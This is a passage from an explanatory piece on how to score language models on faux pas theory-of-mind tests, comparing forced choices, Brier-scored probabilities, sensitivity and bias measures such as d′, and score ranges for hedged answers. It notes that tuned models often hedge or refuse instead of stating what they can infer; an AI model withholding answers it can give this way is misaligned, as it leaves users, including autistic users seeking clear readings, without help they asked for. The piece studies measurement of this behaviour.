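Forced choices hide the behaviour that caused the dispute, so a model that hedges in every ordinary conversation can get the same score as one that never does. Like the likelihood wording, they also discard degrees of confidence. A comparison with people is fair only if they too must choose, since some people who could give a sensible free answer might find neither option satisfactory.

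### Asking for a probability

A researcher who wants to know how confident the model is can ask it for the probability that Lisa did not know, then grade the answer with the Brier score. An answer of p scores (p − 1)² if Lisa did not know and p² if she did, so lower is better. An answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25, while an answer of 0.95 scores 0.0025 if she did not know and 0.9025 if she did.

This rule rewards honesty. If the model's actual probability is q but it states p, it can expect a score of

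q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating confidence doesn't pay, and neither does a retreat to the middle. The score also separates a model at 0.55 from one at 0.95, which give the same answer under the likelihood wording.

On the faux pas test, though, Lisa exists only in the story, so there is no outside fact to check the answer against. Scoring against the key treats her ignorance as certain, so a model that always states a probability of 1 gets a perfect score. Researchers could instead score the stated probability against each person's yes-or-no answer and average the scores. About 92% of people gave the keyed answer to the curtains story and 78% to the apple pie story. The table treats the rest as having answered "yes", which is roughly right because people almost never hedged.

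| Stated probability that the speaker did not know | Brier score against the key | Against people, curtains | Against people, apple pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.197 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.216 |

If we score these replies against people's answers, the best is 0.95 for the curtains story and 0.80 for the pie story. A model would score well by being less sure about the story that divides people more. But this measures how well the model predicts disagreement between people, which can differ from how sure each person is. For example, people disagreed about the colors in the photograph of The Dress, even though many were sure of what they saw.

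Asking for a percentage can also introduce errors. A model may assess Lisa accurately but convert that assessment into a percentage poorly, and the percentage may not match the confidence it would express in words. Kalai and colleagues note that stated probabilities can also sound unnatural, so a model that scores well in this format may not be the most helpful at talking about people.

### Sensitivity and bias

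None of these rules solves the problem that the keyed answer to the belief question is always "no". Of the GPT models' 103 committed answers in Strachan's study, about 101 were either "no" or an accepted "yes" to the one story that allowed it. Their 98% on answered items therefore can't show whether they distinguished speakers who knew from speakers who didn't. A test of that needs stories with each kind of speaker, as in the belief likelihood test.

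Sensitivity is how much a model's answers change with what the speaker knew. Bias is the model's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the story. A simple measure of sensitivity is the share of "did not know" answers when the speaker didn't know, minus the share when the speaker knew. The models in this table are invented.

| Model | "Did not know", speaker unaware | "Did not know", speaker aware | Difference |
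|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "did not know" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Follows the story but favours ignorance | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Often hedges but makes no errors | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

The first column of figures covers only the faux pas stories. In that column, the model that ignores the story ranks first and the model that never makes an error ranks last. Including the other stories reverses the order.

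Psychologists often use a related measure, d′ ("d-prime"). They convert each share to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, and subtract one z-score from the other. For the second model, d′ is 1.64 − (−0.25), or about 1.9. The average of the two z-scores measures bias separately. Shares of 0% and 100% have infinite z-scores, so researchers have to adjust them slightly before converting them.

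Hedged answers need to be counted separately here. The third model would have the same 60-point difference if it hedged on every story in which the speaker was aware, even though it would never have recognised that awareness. Strachan and colleagues coded "didn't know" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "knew" as +1, then averaged the codes for each story. An average of 0 could mean that a model was always unsure, or that it answered "knew" half the time and "didn't know" the other half. Their significance tests avoided this problem by using the counts of all three answers.

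### Which rule suits which question

A study of how a model behaves in use should use ordinary questions without an instruction to guess, and report the number of right, hedged, refused and wrong replies. A reply such as "The story doesn't say, but she probably didn't know" deserves full credit.

How much credit a bare hedge should get depends on the user. Holl-Etten and colleagues had in mind autistic people who might use a chatbot to interpret social situations and who benefit from clear answers. If such a user asks whether a friend meant to be hurtful, "It is unclear" doesn't help them, so strict scoring makes sense. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague for a cruel remark could do more harm by acting on a wrong answer, so penalizing errors is better for that use. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to every real harm, because harms vary with the problem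 and the user. Publishing the counts lets readers apply their own penalties.

Strict scoring of free replies is the wrong way to measure what a model can infer, because it counts caution as ignorance. A forced choice or the likelihood wording is better, with equal numbers of stories in which the speaker did and didn't know. Sensitivity is the main result to report, with bias alongside it. Stated probabilities can add information about the model's confidence, but a poor Brier score alone wouldn't show that the model had failed to understand the story.

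When a test has only free replies, a range is less misleading than a single figure. The range runs from the score with all hedged or refused answers counted as wrong to the score with them counted as right. Model A's range is 60% to 100%, while model B scores 60% either way. For the two GPT models in Strachan's study, the range is 22% to more than 99%, so their answers to the belief question as originally asked are very weak evidence of what they could infer.

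Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires a format that both can handle, which rules out free replies. Asking for a percentage or stating a threshold favours the tuned model, which was trained to follow instructions. Fixed completions avoid most of these problems, and comparing sensitivity instead of accuracy avoids mistaking a difference in bias for a difference in knowledge. Separately counting the tuned model's hedged answers and refusals in free text would then show how often it doesn't state what it can infer.
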